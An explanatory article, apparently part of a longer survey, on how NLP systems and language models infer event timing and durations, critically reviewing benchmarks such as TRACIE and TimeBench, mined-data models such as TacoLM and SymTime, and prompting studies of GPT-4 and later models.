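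The 82.5% estimate for TRACIE therefore helps in judging whether a program uses the stories. A program that scores 80% when given the stories may not be using them at all, whereas 95% would be hard to reach without reading them. The dividing line is uncertain. If the 65% comes from the same 100 items that the researchers checked, as they seem to say, sampling error alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 78% to 87%.

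### The human score in TimeBench

*TIMEBENCH* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined ten datasets on time, including 500 items from TRACIE's ordinary test set, and compared general-purpose language models with people. It lists human performance on TRACIE as 82.5%, the same figure as above but with a different meaning.

Chu and colleagues explain in their appendix that the human scores come from the original papers unless they state otherwise, and they list no exception for TRACIE. They don't describe testing people on the 500 items. In the TRACIE paper, the only human score of 82.5% is the estimate for when the stories are hidden, listed in a column headed "Human". The score in TimeBench is therefore almost certainly that estimate, though Chu and colleagues don't say so. The models they tested, however, were given the stories.

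| Dataset | Human score in the original paper | Human score in TimeBench |
|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, exact match | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| TimeDial | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| DurationQA, exact match | None | 64% |
| TRACIE | 98% with the story, 82.5% estimated without it | 82.5% |

The 82.5% is an estimate of how people would score with the stories hidden. The researchers judged how many items could be answered without the stories and assumed that a person would guess the others. Nobody took the whole test that way. Wenzel noticed that the stories were hidden but treated the figure as a result people had achieved, remarking that they still did better than programs that could read the stories.

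The MC-TACO score has a milder version of the same fault. Chu and colleagues cut each question to four answers, two of them right, but kept the expert's score from the original test, which had about seven answers per question. Exact match is easier with fewer answers. If we roughly assume that the expert judged 96% of single answers correctly, the score with four answers would be about 85%.

Both mistakes make people look less accurate than they are. This underestimate mattered little for TRACIE in 2023, because the best model Chu and colleagues tested scored 66%. It matters more as models improve. A program that got 85% of the TRACIE items right would appear to have overtaken people, although its error rate would be about seven times that of the researchers who read the stories.

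## Training models on durations found in text

Zhou, Richardson and colleagues used only a fifth of TRACIE for training because they expected a program to learn most of what it knows about time from other sources. Ordinary text is the obvious source. "Jack rested for two hours before the speech" contains both an event and its duration, so a program can collect the pair without anyone having to judge how long people rest. Researchers use the term *distant supervision* for training on labels that a program finds through patterns in text, with none written by annotators. Wenzel's survey of such methods uses the broader term "weak supervision".

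Duration labels taken from text cost almost nothing to collect, so a model can learn from millions of them. However, they are less reliable than annotators' labels because of reporting bias.

### Counting phrases on the web

An early version of the method used web search counts instead of a language model. *Using Query Patterns to Learn the Duration of Events* (Gusev, Chambers and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that sent phrases to Yahoo's search engine and recorded how many pages contained each one. To estimate how long people run for, it searched for "ran for * seconds", "ran for * minutes" and so on up to decades, where the star stands for any one word. It also searched for "was running for * hours" and "spent * hours running", again with each unit of time. The counts for the eight units gave a rough prior for how long running lasts.

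The raw counts made many events look far too long. For example, "was saying" appeared most often with "years" because people write sentences such as "he's been saying for years that the bridge is unsafe", where "years" is the length of the habit and each remark takes only seconds. "Run" had a large peak at years for the same reason, and "smile" had a smaller one.

Gusev and colleagues could not separate single events from habits, but they could correct for the fact that "for years" is common whatever the verb. They divided each count by the count for the same phrase without the verb. Suppose "was saying" appears with seconds on 20 pages and with years on 400. Suppose also that "for * seconds" appears on a million pages in total and "for * years" on 40 million. The rates are then 20 per million for seconds and 10 per million for years, so seconds has the higher rate.

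The program learned durations that look sensible, such as minutes for talking to tourism leaders, hours for driving, weeks for travel and years for building a museum. On the news articles that Pan and colleagues had annotated, it chose the right unit or a neighbouring one 66.5% of the time. A program trained on the annotators' answers scored 62.4%, and always answering "months" would have scored 59.2%. The four-point difference between the two programs could be chance, but even equal accuracy would be a good result for a method that needed no annotators.

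The searches contributed less than these scores suggest. When a verb did not produce enough pages for all three phrases, the program defaulted to "months". Only 26% of events in the articles used to develop the program had enough pages, so the web counts probably determined about one answer in four.

The program also searched for verbs on their own, because adding the subject or object left too few pages to count. *Improving Event Duration Prediction* points out that this loses a lot of information, since watching a film takes about two hours and watching a bird fly past takes about ten seconds. Online workers who saw only the event word matched the annotators 42.1% of the time, less often than if they had always answered "months". When they saw the subject and object too, they matched 56.7% of the time.

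### Training on the sentences themselves

Zhou, Ning and colleagues trained a model instead of counting, so that it could take the rest of the sentence into account. Their program searched Gigaword, a large archive of newswire, for five kinds of information about time.

| Sentence | What the program records |
|---|---|
| Jack rested for 2 hours before the speech | Duration: hours |
| Jane makes breakfast every day | Frequency: daily |
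| We went to a bar last Friday | Typical time: Friday |
| I went hiking yesterday | Upper limit on duration: a day |
| The phone rang while I was in the bathroom | The ringing lasted no longer than the time in the bathroom |

The last two kinds give indirect evidence of durations, to get round reporting bias.

The program collected 25 million examples, and the researchers used 4.3 million of them to train BERT further. They deleted the phrase about time from each example. For instance, the model received "Jack rested before the speech" and had to predict "hours". They also counted near misses as partly right, because "days" is a better guess than "seconds" when the answer is "weeks". Without this training, BERT did not seem to capture which units of time are close to each other, since its guesses for a group of events that lasted days did not cluster around days.

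The trained model, TacoLM, had an average error of 0.75 units when predicting the durations of events from a different collection of news, compared with 1.33 for BERT. Accuracy in judging whether an event lasted more or less than a day rose from 73.7% to 81.7%. But on MC-TACO's questions about duration, the share of questions with every answer judged correctly rose only from 33.4% to 34.6%. TacoLM learned to predict a unit of time, and knowing that a speech takes hours does not help a model decide that it could last one hour but not nine.

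The 0.75 also overstates the model's ability a little. The researchers found the test events with the same patterns as the training examples, so each was an event whose duration a journalist had stated. An annotator then removed those with unlikely or unguessable values, which left 300 of the 1,774 events across all kinds of temporal knowledge. A test like this would rarely include an event such as opening a door, so the result gives little idea of whether TacoLM learned the durations that writers leave out, which are the ones a reader of stories most needs.

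### Learning when events start

To place events on a timeline, a model also needs information about how far apart they start. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues collected this information from Wikipedia in two ways.

Their program first looked for sentences that contained "before" or "after". From "I purchased a lot of food before I went to the park", it recorded that the purchase started before the visit. This gave 2.8 million pairs of events in a known order, but not the time between them.

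The program then searched each passage for dates and clock times. For example, someone goes to the park on January 1st and writes an online review on "the 10th". The program took the missing month from the nearest earlier date, treated both dates as starting times, and calculated a gap of nine days. It recorded each gap as the closest of seven units: minutes or less, hours, days, weeks, months, years, and decades or more. Nine days is closest to weeks, so it recorded the visit as starting weeks before the review. This gave another 700,000 pairs.

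Dates can link events that writers rarely join in one sentence. Hardly anyone writes "I went to the park before I reviewed it", because the order is obvious. Yao and Huang had already found that single sentences miss many ordered pairs of events. They collected 19,000 pairs from narrative paragraphs, and only 195 of them appeared in earlier collections that relied on single sentences.

The researchers used both sets to train T5-Large, a general language model from Google. Each example stated that one event started before or after another, and the model had to judge whether the statement was true. The order was reversed in half of the examples. For the dated pairs, the model also received some of the surrounding paragraph and had to give the length of time between the events. The researchers mixed in a million paragraphs of ordinary prose from Project Gutenberg books so that the model would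 keep its general language ability. They named the trained model PtnTime, short for "pattern time".

They then trained versions on each set alone and tested them on TRACIE's questions about when events start.

| Training before TRACIE | Correct on starts |
|---|---|
| None (T5-Large) | 68.1% |
| Pairs from single sentences only | 63.7% |
| Dated pairs only | 79.9% |
| Both | 80.6% |

The 700,000 dated pairs produced nearly all the gain, while training on only the 2.8 million single-sentence pairs gave worse results than using neither set. The researchers credit the dated pairs with supplying knowledge that a model can't learn from short stretches of text. The format of the single-sentence pairs may also have contributed. They came without a paragraph, so a model trained only on them had no practice in combining a statement with a passage, as TRACIE requires.

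### Adding a duration to find an end

Text gives even less help with ends, so Zhou, Richardson and colleagues calculated them. Their second model, SymTime, rests on the equation that links starts, ends and durations. Event X ends before event Y starts if

start of X + duration of X < start of Y

and moving everything to one side gives

(start of X − start of Y) + duration of X < 0

PtnTime estimates the time between the starts of events X and Y. A second copy of T5-Large, trained on more than a million durations from the TacoLM data, estimates how long X lasts. Each model gives a probability for each of seven units, from minutes to decades. SymTime numbers the units from 0 to 6 and averages them for each model, weighted by the probabilities.

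Nadia found Tom unpacking in a sandy hall. He must have packed before he went away, though the story doesn't mention it. Suppose the two models give these probabilities that he finished packing before he and Nadia cooked the pasta.

| | Minutes (0) | Hours (1) | Days (2) | Weeks (3) | Months (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the starts | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 2.9 |
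| Length of the packing | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |

The packing started first, so the gap is negative. The sum, −2.9 + 0.4 = −2.5, is also negative, so SymTime correctly predicts that the packing ended before the cooking started.

The −2.5 is not an amount of time. If Tom began packing a week before supper and took half an hour, he finished a week less half an hour before supper, and no sum of unit numbers will produce that. The method works because the question only requires knowing whether the packing was shorter than the gap. Larger units have larger numbers, so comparing the numbers gives the same answer as comparing the times. The numbers can't be used to add durations, since two consecutive trips of a few days each would come to 2 + 2 = 4, which means months.

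The comparison fails when both values fall in the same unit. If Tom's trip lasted four days and began five days before the supper, it was over by the supper, but both values count as days, and −2 + 2 = 0 favours neither answer. When both values are in minutes, the sum also loses the order of the starts, because the gap is zero whichever event came first.

The models never put all their probability on one unit of time, so the small probabilities they give to other units decide the answer. Suppose the gap is 90% minutes and 10% hours, and the duration is 80% minutes and 20% hours. The sum is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, and SymTime answers "after". The answer depends on how much weight each model gives to hours, even though neither event took hours. TRACIE's stories are about everyday incidents, so this must happen fairly often. SymTime could judge a distraction as short as Farrah's correctly only by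 luck.

Averaging causes a smaller problem when a model's prediction for "running" is split between minutes and years, as Gusev and colleagues' web counts were. The average would be 2.5, so the model would treat running as something that takes days or weeks. The researchers also point out that their rule cannot handle an event that ends exactly when the other begins.

### What the models got right

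The fairest comparison uses the balanced version of TRACIE's training set.

| | Starts | Ends | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 68.1% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| T5-Large, first trained on 20,000 MATRES examples | 76.3% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| PtnTime | 80.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| SymTime | 81.2% | 77.0% | 78.9% |
| SymTime, with no TRACIE training | 77.0% | 73.1% | 74.9% |

Pairs that a program collected from Wikipedia were more helpful than 20,000 examples labelled by people. The comparison slightly disadvantages the labelled examples, which come from MATRES and cover only events that news articles mention, while TRACIE asks about events that stories leave out. SymTime's rule then added almost four points on questions about when events end, which PtnTime answered without a calculation.

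The most impressive result is in the last row. Without training on any TRACIE examples, SymTime beat every ordinary model trained on the balanced set, including a much larger version of T5 that scored 70.5%. It didn't need training on the odd phrase "ends before" because the researchers had built its meaning into the rule.

Answering every question about a story correctly is much harder than answering a single question correctly. With the original, unbalanced training set, SymTime answered 80.6% of questions correctly, but it got every question right for only 32.0% of stories. T5-Large did so for 22.6% of stories, and always giving the most common answer would have done so for 18.1%.

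The mined pairs also helped on MATRES itself, mainly when labelled examples were scarce. With about 1,200 training examples, SymTime got 86.1% and T5-Large 77.4%. With the full training set, they got 89.6% and 87.5%.

### Knowledge or reasoning

Hiding the stories shows more clearly what the models had gained.

| | With the story | Story hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 67.9% | 52.6% | 15.3 |
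| PtnTime | 76.6% | 72.2% | 4.4 |
| SymTime | 78.9% | 75.3% | 3.6 |

Mining raised the score by about 20 points for PtnTime and 23 for SymTime without the stories, but by only 9 and 11 with them. So the models mostly learned general knowledge about events, such as that people buy food before a trip to the park. This is real temporal commonsense, and T5-Large evidently had little of it in a usable form.

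A rough calculation suggests that SymTime was right on about 60% of the items that test the other skill, building a timeline from the particular story. The researchers estimated that 65% of TRACIE's items don't require the story. If SymTime guessed on the other 35% when the story was hidden, it got half of them right, which accounts for 17.5 of the 75.3 points it scored. The remaining 57.8 points came from the 65%, so it was right on about 89% of those. If it did equally well on them when it could see the story, the other items contributed 78.9 − 57.8 = 21.1 of a possible 35 points, or about 60%.

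SymTime may therefore have been only ten points better than a coin toss on the items that need the story. That figure depends on an estimate from a small sample, and the true figure would be lower if the story also helped with some of the other items. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, writing that their models had improved less on items that require a timeline of more than two events.

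This is not surprising, because the model learned from 3.5 million pairs of dated events how two events usually relate, and no pair required it to work out a third relation from two others. A reader does this when concluding that Nadia parked before supper because she parked while Tom was unpacking and he finished unpacking before supper.

### Durations that come out too long

The researchers noticed that SymTime tended to predict "after" in questions about when events end. They suggested that biases in its training text led it to overestimate durations. Overestimating an event's duration would make the event seem to end after the next one begins.

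The error may account for some of SymTime's success on ends, because it suits the test. The researchers balanced the training set but not the test set, so always answering "after" would score 69.8% on ends. SymTime scored 77.0%, about seven points higher, and without TRACIE training it scored 73.1%, only about three points higher.

Reporting bias probably explains the long durations. In TacoLM's duration data, "seconds" appeared about a tenth as often as "years". Most of what a person does in a day takes seconds or minutes, so the data badly underrepresents short events.

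Zhou, Ning and colleagues gave rare time units, such as seconds, more weight during training to make up for their overall shortage in the text. Without this weighting, TacoLM's average error on the news events rose from 0.75 units to 0.84. But weighting can't add missing sentences about how long a particular event takes, such as opening a door.

The choice of texts probably matters too. Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary between genres. SymTime learned its durations from newswire and the gaps between events from Wikipedia, which covers careers, wars and institutions more than household accidents. TRACIE's stories are about everyday events, such as getting braces or dropping a ball in a lake.

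*Mitigating Reporting Bias for Semi-supervised Temporal Commonsense Inference with Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Cai, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tried to correct the durations of individual events by inferring them from other facts. Suppose one text gives 15 minutes for browning meat, and another mentions that a man gets up while his wife browns the meat. Then getting up takes at most 15 minutes, even if the only people who state a time for it needed an hour.

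Their model, SLEER, turns such reasoning into rules that it must roughly obey during training. One rule is that if X happens while Y is going on, and Y takes minutes, then X takes seconds or minutes. The model is never sure of any of these facts, so the rule has to work with probabilities. In the paper's example, someone opens a door while taking a break:

1. The model gives 0.7 to "the opening happened while the break was going on" and 0.8 to "the break took minutes". The score for both together is 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5.
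2. It gives 0.15 to "the opening took seconds" and 0.2 to "the opening took minutes". The score for one or the other is 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35.
3. The rule's own score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, where 1 would mean that the model's beliefs fully respect it.

The shortfall of 0.15 counts as an error, which training reduces. The model can reduce it by giving more probability to a short opening, as the researchers want. It can also do so by becoming less sure about the break, so a rule may sometimes weaken a correct belief.

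Cai and colleagues tested SLEER on 1,664 events whose durations Pan's annotators had judged, which is a better test than using durations taken from text. SLEER's average error was 1.39 units, compared with 1.61 for TacoLM and 1.72 for plain BERT. Without the rules, the error rose to 1.80, so training on the mined sentences alone made the model slightly worse than plain BERT, as one would expect from reporting bias. But a simpler way of training BERT on the same kind of sentences, also without rules, had an error of 1.48, and SLEER's gain over that model is much smaller.

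Other results were mixed. SLEER matched TacoLM on the news events and did slightly worse on Vashishtha and colleagues' data, with an error of 1.55 against 1.49. On three of MC-TACO's five kinds of question, the share of questions answered fully correctly rose from 40.0% to 40.9%. The duration rules each set an upper limit, so they can shorten an estimate but never lengthen one. This helps when estimates are biased towards long durations, but would not help with events that text makes seem too short.

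### When a model supplies the facts

Later researchers had much more capable language models and began using them to produce the training facts. Nair and colleagues built the dataset TComQA in this way, using summaries of chat conversations and news:

1. A version of T5 that they had trained on MC-TACO reads a short text and writes a question about one of the five kinds of temporal commonsense.
2. A simple check keeps the question if it contains a phrase such as "how long" and shares at least one important word with the text.
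3. A version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, also trained on MC-TACO, answers it.

Given "Emma will be home soon and she will let Will know", the system might produce the question "When will Emma be home?" and the answer "6PM". It generated 17,000 question-answer pairs. Online judges checked 150 of the answers and accepted 81% overall and about 77% of those on duration.

Emma's text contains no clock time, so the answer comes from what Llama 2 had already learned about when people get home. The method therefore passes what one model has learned on to another, though the paper describes it as extracting commonsense from text. It avoids the narrow patterns that TacoLM relied on, because the text doesn't need to include a phrase like "for two hours". It doesn't remove reporting bias, because Llama 2 also learned from text.

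Nair and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on TComQA and compared it with the version trained on MC-TACO. The experts judged that the new version answered 129 of 150 test questions correctly and the old one 127. On duration questions, the new version got 26 of 30 right and the old one 27. The researchers also report that the new answers resembled the reference answers more closely for duration, typical time and frequency. But with only 30 questions of each kind, a difference of one or two answers is no evidence that the new version infers timing more accurately.

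General models may now need less of this training. In 2020, researchers had to teach BERT that weeks are closer to days than to seconds, and SymTime's designers numbered the units of time by hand. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied seven language models that had no special training on time. They gave each model descriptions of situations with time spans from one day to 500 years and measured how its internal state changed. The state's position along one direction, from short to long, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the span, so going from one day to ten days moved it about as far as going from one year to ten years. SymTime's unit numbers are a crude version of this scale.

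The prompts in that experiment stated the time span or hinted at it. A model can place "three years" correctly between a month and a century without knowing that a museum takes about that long to build. Gupta and Shenk also report that the parts of a model that encode the span most strongly do not match the parts that use it.

A model that learns durations from what people write can also misjudge how long its own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for a task and then timed them. The stronger models' median estimates were four to six times too long, with tens of seconds or minutes predicted for tasks that took under ten seconds. These times are plausible for a person, and nearly everything written about how long such tasks take describes people doing them, so even a model that had learned perfectly from the text would overestimate its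 own times.

In Yu and colleagues' test on social media posts, models trained on about 3,450 labelled posts scored between 0.05 and 0.38 on F1, averaged over the three possible lengths of stay and weighted by how common each was. GLM-4V, a general model given only instructions and a few worked examples, scored 0.86. This suggests, but does not establish, that training a small model on durations is no longer worthwhile.

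But about 70% of the posts have the label "more than 30 days", and a program that gave that answer every time would score about 0.58. The trained models did not learn even to do that, which suggests that something went wrong in their training or scoring. The labels also favour general models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were among the models that helped write the labels, and they scored 0.83 and 0.82 against them. The crowdworkers' own answers scored 0.37.

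## Testing general language models

SymTime learned from millions of examples about time before its designers tested it. A general model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gets no such preparation and has to rely on its ordinary training to answer a *prompt*, which contains the question and any instructions. Researchers can add a few solved examples to the prompt and can ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

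### Good on durations, poor on stories

In 2023, Chu and colleagues ran GPT-4 and other general models on the ten datasets in TimeBench. On the four datasets about temporal commonsense, GPT-4 averaged 84.1%, compared with 91.4% for people. On TRACIE, which asks about events that stories leave out, GPT-4 did about as well as a rule that ignores the stories.

| | Correct on TRACIE |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, with solved examples | 62.8% |
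| GPT-4, with solved examples and written-out reasoning | 66.4% |
| Always giving the most common answer for each type of statement | 64.1% |
| SymTime, with no TRACIE training | 74.9% |
| SymTime, trained on TRACIE | 80.6% |

The GPT-4 scores come from a random sample of 500 of TRACIE's 4,248 test items, so each could be about four points too high or too low. GPT-4 could hardly have learned from a few solved examples which answers are most common, so its score probably reflects some real knowledge. It still scored roughly ten points below the untrained SymTime. Llama 2 reached 67.0% when it wrote out its reasoning, but the open models' scores on TRACIE are all whole numbers, which suggests that Chu and colleagues tested them on only about 100 items.

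TRACIE's design casts doubt on Chu and colleagues' conclusion that models know a good deal about time but are poor at working out relations that a text only implies. The split between the scores fits that conclusion, but general knowledge alone, without the stories, should be enough to score about 82.5% on TRACIE. GPT-4 scored far lower, so it must also have missed many items that need only the kind of knowledge it showed on other datasets.

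TRACIE's odd use of "ends before" may be partly to blame, since GPT-4 had to pick up the phrase's meaning from the prompt. Questions in the commonsense datasets are also easier to answer by elimination. One TimeBench question asks how often two characters talk, and the choices are each century, once a century, once a day and every night.

Asking models to write out their reasoning did not reliably improve their scores. It raised GPT-4's TRACIE score by 3.6 points when the prompt contained solved examples, but lowered it from 64.8% to 58.0% when the prompt had none. Across several models, it lowered scores on commonsense questions by about 15%, even with solved examples. Chu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning can't make up for a fact the model lacks.

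GPT-4's accuracy on event durations also varies between studies. In TimeBench, it got every answer right on 92.8% of the questions about how long events last, its best result for any kind of commonsense. But in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that duration was one of its two weakest areas on MC-TACO, where it got only about 40% of the duration questions fully right.

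Having four answers per question instead of about seven explains little of the gap. A model that gets all four right 92.8% of the time judges about 98% of single answers correctly, so it should get all seven right about 88% of the time. The solved examples may also have made it obvious that two of the four are usually right. Prompts can make a large difference. In Qiu and colleagues' test, adding solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's exact-match score on the whole of MC-TACO from 28% to 50%. A small model fine-tuned for the task scored 44%, and the human expert 76%.

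### Yes to "before" and yes to "after"

Qiu and colleagues checked whether models give consistent answers about the order of events. If a model answers yes to whether Nadia parked before she cooked, it should answer no to whether she parked after. They took 224 questions about which of two events in a passage came first and made a second version of each by swapping "before" and "after", which reverses the right answer.

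With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered both versions correctly 67.4% of the time. It contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both 27.2% of the time, and got both wrong, reversing the order of events, in the remaining 5.4%. When its two answers were compatible, they gave the right order about 93% of the time. The other models contradicted themselves more often, and the best version of Llama 2 did so on 49% of the pairs.

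Qiu and colleagues blame the training text. They found that sentence order is only a weak guide to the order of events, especially without words like "before". Models gave only a slightly higher probability to a series of events told in order than to the same series reversed. Public collections of practice tasks for language models also contained few tasks about time.

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce these contradictions by changing the prompt. Their method has three steps:

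1. The model rewrites the question with the opposite relation. For example, "Chad found the cap before he got off of the ride" becomes "Chad found the cap after he got off of the ride".
2. The model answers the rewritten question.
3. The model answers the original question while taking its answer to the rewritten one into account. It doesn't have to stick to that answer.

The third step matters because the model may get the rewritten question wrong. Simply reversing the answer from step 2 worked less well.

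| | TRACIE, ordinary prompt | TRACIE, with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, small version | 57.4% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3, large version | 79.9% | 86.5% |

Each prompt contained three solved examples. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 did about as well as SymTime did after training on TRACIE. Asking them to write out their reasoning added almost nothing, but asking the opposite question added about six points. On MC-TACO, GPT-4o with the new method got every answer right for 66.2% of questions, below the human expert's 75.8%.

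The best TRACIE scores are only a little above the rough estimate of 82.5% for answering without the stories. Kim and Hwang did not test the models without the stories, so it is unclear how much the models used them.

Kim and Hwang also report that their method makes models more consistent. But they count a group of related questions as inconsistent if any answer is wrong, so a model that gets two opposite questions wrong counts as inconsistent even though its answers don't contradict each other. A large enough rise in accuracy therefore lowers their measure of inconsistency, whether or not the model contradicts itself less.

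All four models date from 2024, and their scores show what a good prompt could achieve then. Much more capable models have appeared since, and the strongest models of 2026 may well score higher, though their training data may also have included some of TRACIE's answers.

### A whole timeline at once

In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues used their 360 narratives to test whether models can place every event in a story, which questions about one pair of events don't show. They gave each model a story, a list of its events and definitions of Allen's thirteen interval relations, and asked for a grid with a symbol for how each event related to every other. The median story has 17 events, which requires 272 symbols, and the story with the most events has 78, which requires 6,006. Every pair appears in the grid twice, once in each direction, so the researchers could also check for contradictions.

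The experiment tested five models and cost about nine dollars. Not all of the developers publish model sizes, but three of the models have "Flash" or "Lite" in their names, which usually indicates a faster and cheaper version.

"Before" is the right answer for 60.7% of the pairs, so a program that always gives that answer is 60.7% accurate. The researchers therefore relied mainly on *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the thirteen relations. The program has a precision of 0.607 and a recall of 1 for "before", which gives an F1 of 0.755. It scores zero on the other twelve relations, so its macro-F1 is 0.755 ÷ 13, or 0.058.

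| | Macro-F1 | Accuracy on all pairs | Pairs answered | Accuracy on answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 45.2% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 35.0% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 32.8% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 20.2% | 34.5% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Always "before" | 0.058 | 60.7% | 100% | 60.7% |

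The models left many pairs unanswered mainly because they miscounted symbols. If a row had the wrong number of symbols, the scoring program could not match the symbols to events, so it discarded the whole row. About 18% of DeepSeek's rows had this problem, and more than three quarters of those were off by exactly one symbol.

Sakhawat and colleagues later wrote a less strict program to read the answers. If a row is one symbol too long but has "before" ten times in a row, most of those ten places must be "before" wherever the extra symbol is. The program recovered such answers and filled some gaps from the other half of the grid, which raised DeepSeek's share of answered pairs to 83.6% and its macro-F1 to 0.301. DeepSeek's accuracy was then about equal to that of always answering "before".

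Accuracy on the pairs that DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna answered is a better measure of how well they understood the stories, but it overstates their understanding because most of those pairs came from short stories. DeepSeek was right on 75.3% of the pairs it answered, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before". Its accuracy fell from 82% on stories with at most 15 events to 69% on stories with more than 40. The number of events, not the number of words, predicted the scores, though stories with many events may also be more complicated.

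The better models had the most trouble with flashbacks. The list of events in the prompt usually followed the order of telling, so it could mislead a model in the same way as the story. DeepSeek placed 91% to 92% of its answered "before" and "after" pairs correctly when either the story or the list gave the two events in their true order. When both put the later event first, it got 74% right, and GPT-6-Luna got 71%. A program that followed the order of telling would have got all these pairs wrong, so the two models understood most flashbacks. Gemini apparently relied on the list and was usually wrong when the list put the later event first.

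No model scored above an F1 of 0.07 on overlaps in Allen's sense. DeepSeek labelled about a quarter of them "before". Recognising an overlap means judging when an event ended, which people also find difficult. Overlaps make up only 2.5% of the pairs, and the researchers have not yet measured how well people agree on them. The researchers' own labels are inconsistent in 32 of the narratives, where they marked one event as meeting a second, the second as meeting a third, and the first as also meeting the third. This is impossible because the second event must take some time.

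The researchers also checked whether the models got two relations right but failed to infer a third that follows from them. Such cases made up only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart. When DeepSeek and the other models got a pair right, they had usually also identified the relations that implied it. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the models mostly misread the story and seldom fail to reason from what they have read. But they counted unanswered pairs as errors here, and discarding a row also removes many of an event's other relations, so formatting problems could have produced part of this pattern.

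Consistency was a poor sign of accuracy. DeepSeek contradicted itself on only 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both directions, but it was wrong on a quarter of all the pairs it answered. A program that changed as few answers as possible to make each timeline logically consistent improved DeepSeek's accuracy on those pairs by less than a tenth of a point. This doesn't conflict with Kim and Hwang's gains, because their models could go back to the story, while the program had only the models' answers.

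Each model had one attempt at each story, with one prompt and one answer format. The results show that these models can't reliably write out a large timeline in this form, but are weaker evidence about the models' reasoning. The researchers make no claims about how size affects the results. A stronger model might still make mistakes with flashbacks, but that would need a separate test. A model that could write and run a short program to print the grid would avoid the counting errors.

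### Finished, or still going on

Other researchers tested whether models can tell if an event finished. In an early study of the grammar behind this, *Do pretrained transformers infer telicity like humans?*, Zhao, Ngui and colleagues (2021) asked 119 people, and four versions of BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, to choose "in" or "for" in sentences such as "John swam ___ 30 minutes". This choice is the usual test of whether an event has a natural endpoint.

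With familiar verbs, the models' choices mostly matched people's. The researchers then replaced the verbs and nouns with invented words, leaving only grammar and the unit of time as clues. Both people and models were more likely to choose "for" with years than with seconds, but the models depended more on the unit and people more on the grammar. The models had apparently learned that events lasting years tend to have no natural endpoint, and they used this where the grammar should have mattered more.

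De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 16 short stories from earlier experiments with people, using 30 variations of the prompt. In one story, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs. The models judged whether a phrase was true or false of the story, and could also answer "both" or "can't decide".

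| The story has | Phrase | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The percentages are the share of expected answers. For "ran", the models did about as well as people. For "was running", they mostly answered as if Lena had reached the bottom. Taking the sentence out of its story didn't correct this.

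The expected answers for "was running" are too strict, because "can't decide" is also a good answer. That strictness does not explain the models' poor results, though, since they chose something other than true or false in only 9% of their responses. Pruś and colleagues found that people sometimes assume completion too, but in these stories most people distinguished "ran" from "was running", and the models mostly did not.

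The researchers also asked what caused a later event. In another story, Rob "washed" or "was washing" the dishes while Alisha arranged flowers in a vase, and several sentences later there is a loud noise. People attributed the noise to the dishes more often after "was washing", presumably because Rob may still be at the sink. The models followed the same pattern, but most of them chose the dishes less often than people did. The larger models came closer to people after "was washing". After "washed", about a third of people still chose the dishes, which is reasonable because a stacked plate can fall, but the models seldom did.

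De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on what is typical. Stories usually report an action with an endpoint in the simple past, as in "Lena ran down the stairs", and a model that has seen many such sentences may treat "was running" the same way. The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier.

### What models leave out

TRACIE gives the model the implied event and tests only whether it can tell when the event happened. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models can find the implied facts. Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini read 30 short passages about everyday situations, listed what each passage stated or implied, and then judged how the events were related in time. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 280 people.

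People agreed with most of the models' statements but added many more. For passages from one of the two collections, GPT-4o mini typically produced six statements and people added sixteen. The additions were often about what must have happened beforehand or what would follow. Tom's trip in the story about Nadia is this kind of fact.

The models differed from people most on timing. They matched the majority of people on only 33% to 60% of the questions about the order of events, compared with at least 86% on whether something was an event or a state. People also disagreed among themselves more about timing than about most other things, but the majority almost always chose some order. The models answered "no clear relation" for about a third of the pairs in each collection, while the majority of people gave that answer for 7% of pairs in one collection and none in the other.

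The researchers take this as a sign that models are cautious when a text doesn't state the order. But they gave the model each pair of events in both orders and recorded "no clear relation" if the two answers conflicted, so some of the apparent caution may be the self-contradiction that Qiu and colleagues measured. The comparison is also very small. The percentages for one collection are consistent with 11 timing questions for Mistral and 12 for GPT-4o mini, so a single answer could move a score by eight or nine points.

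### How long it felt

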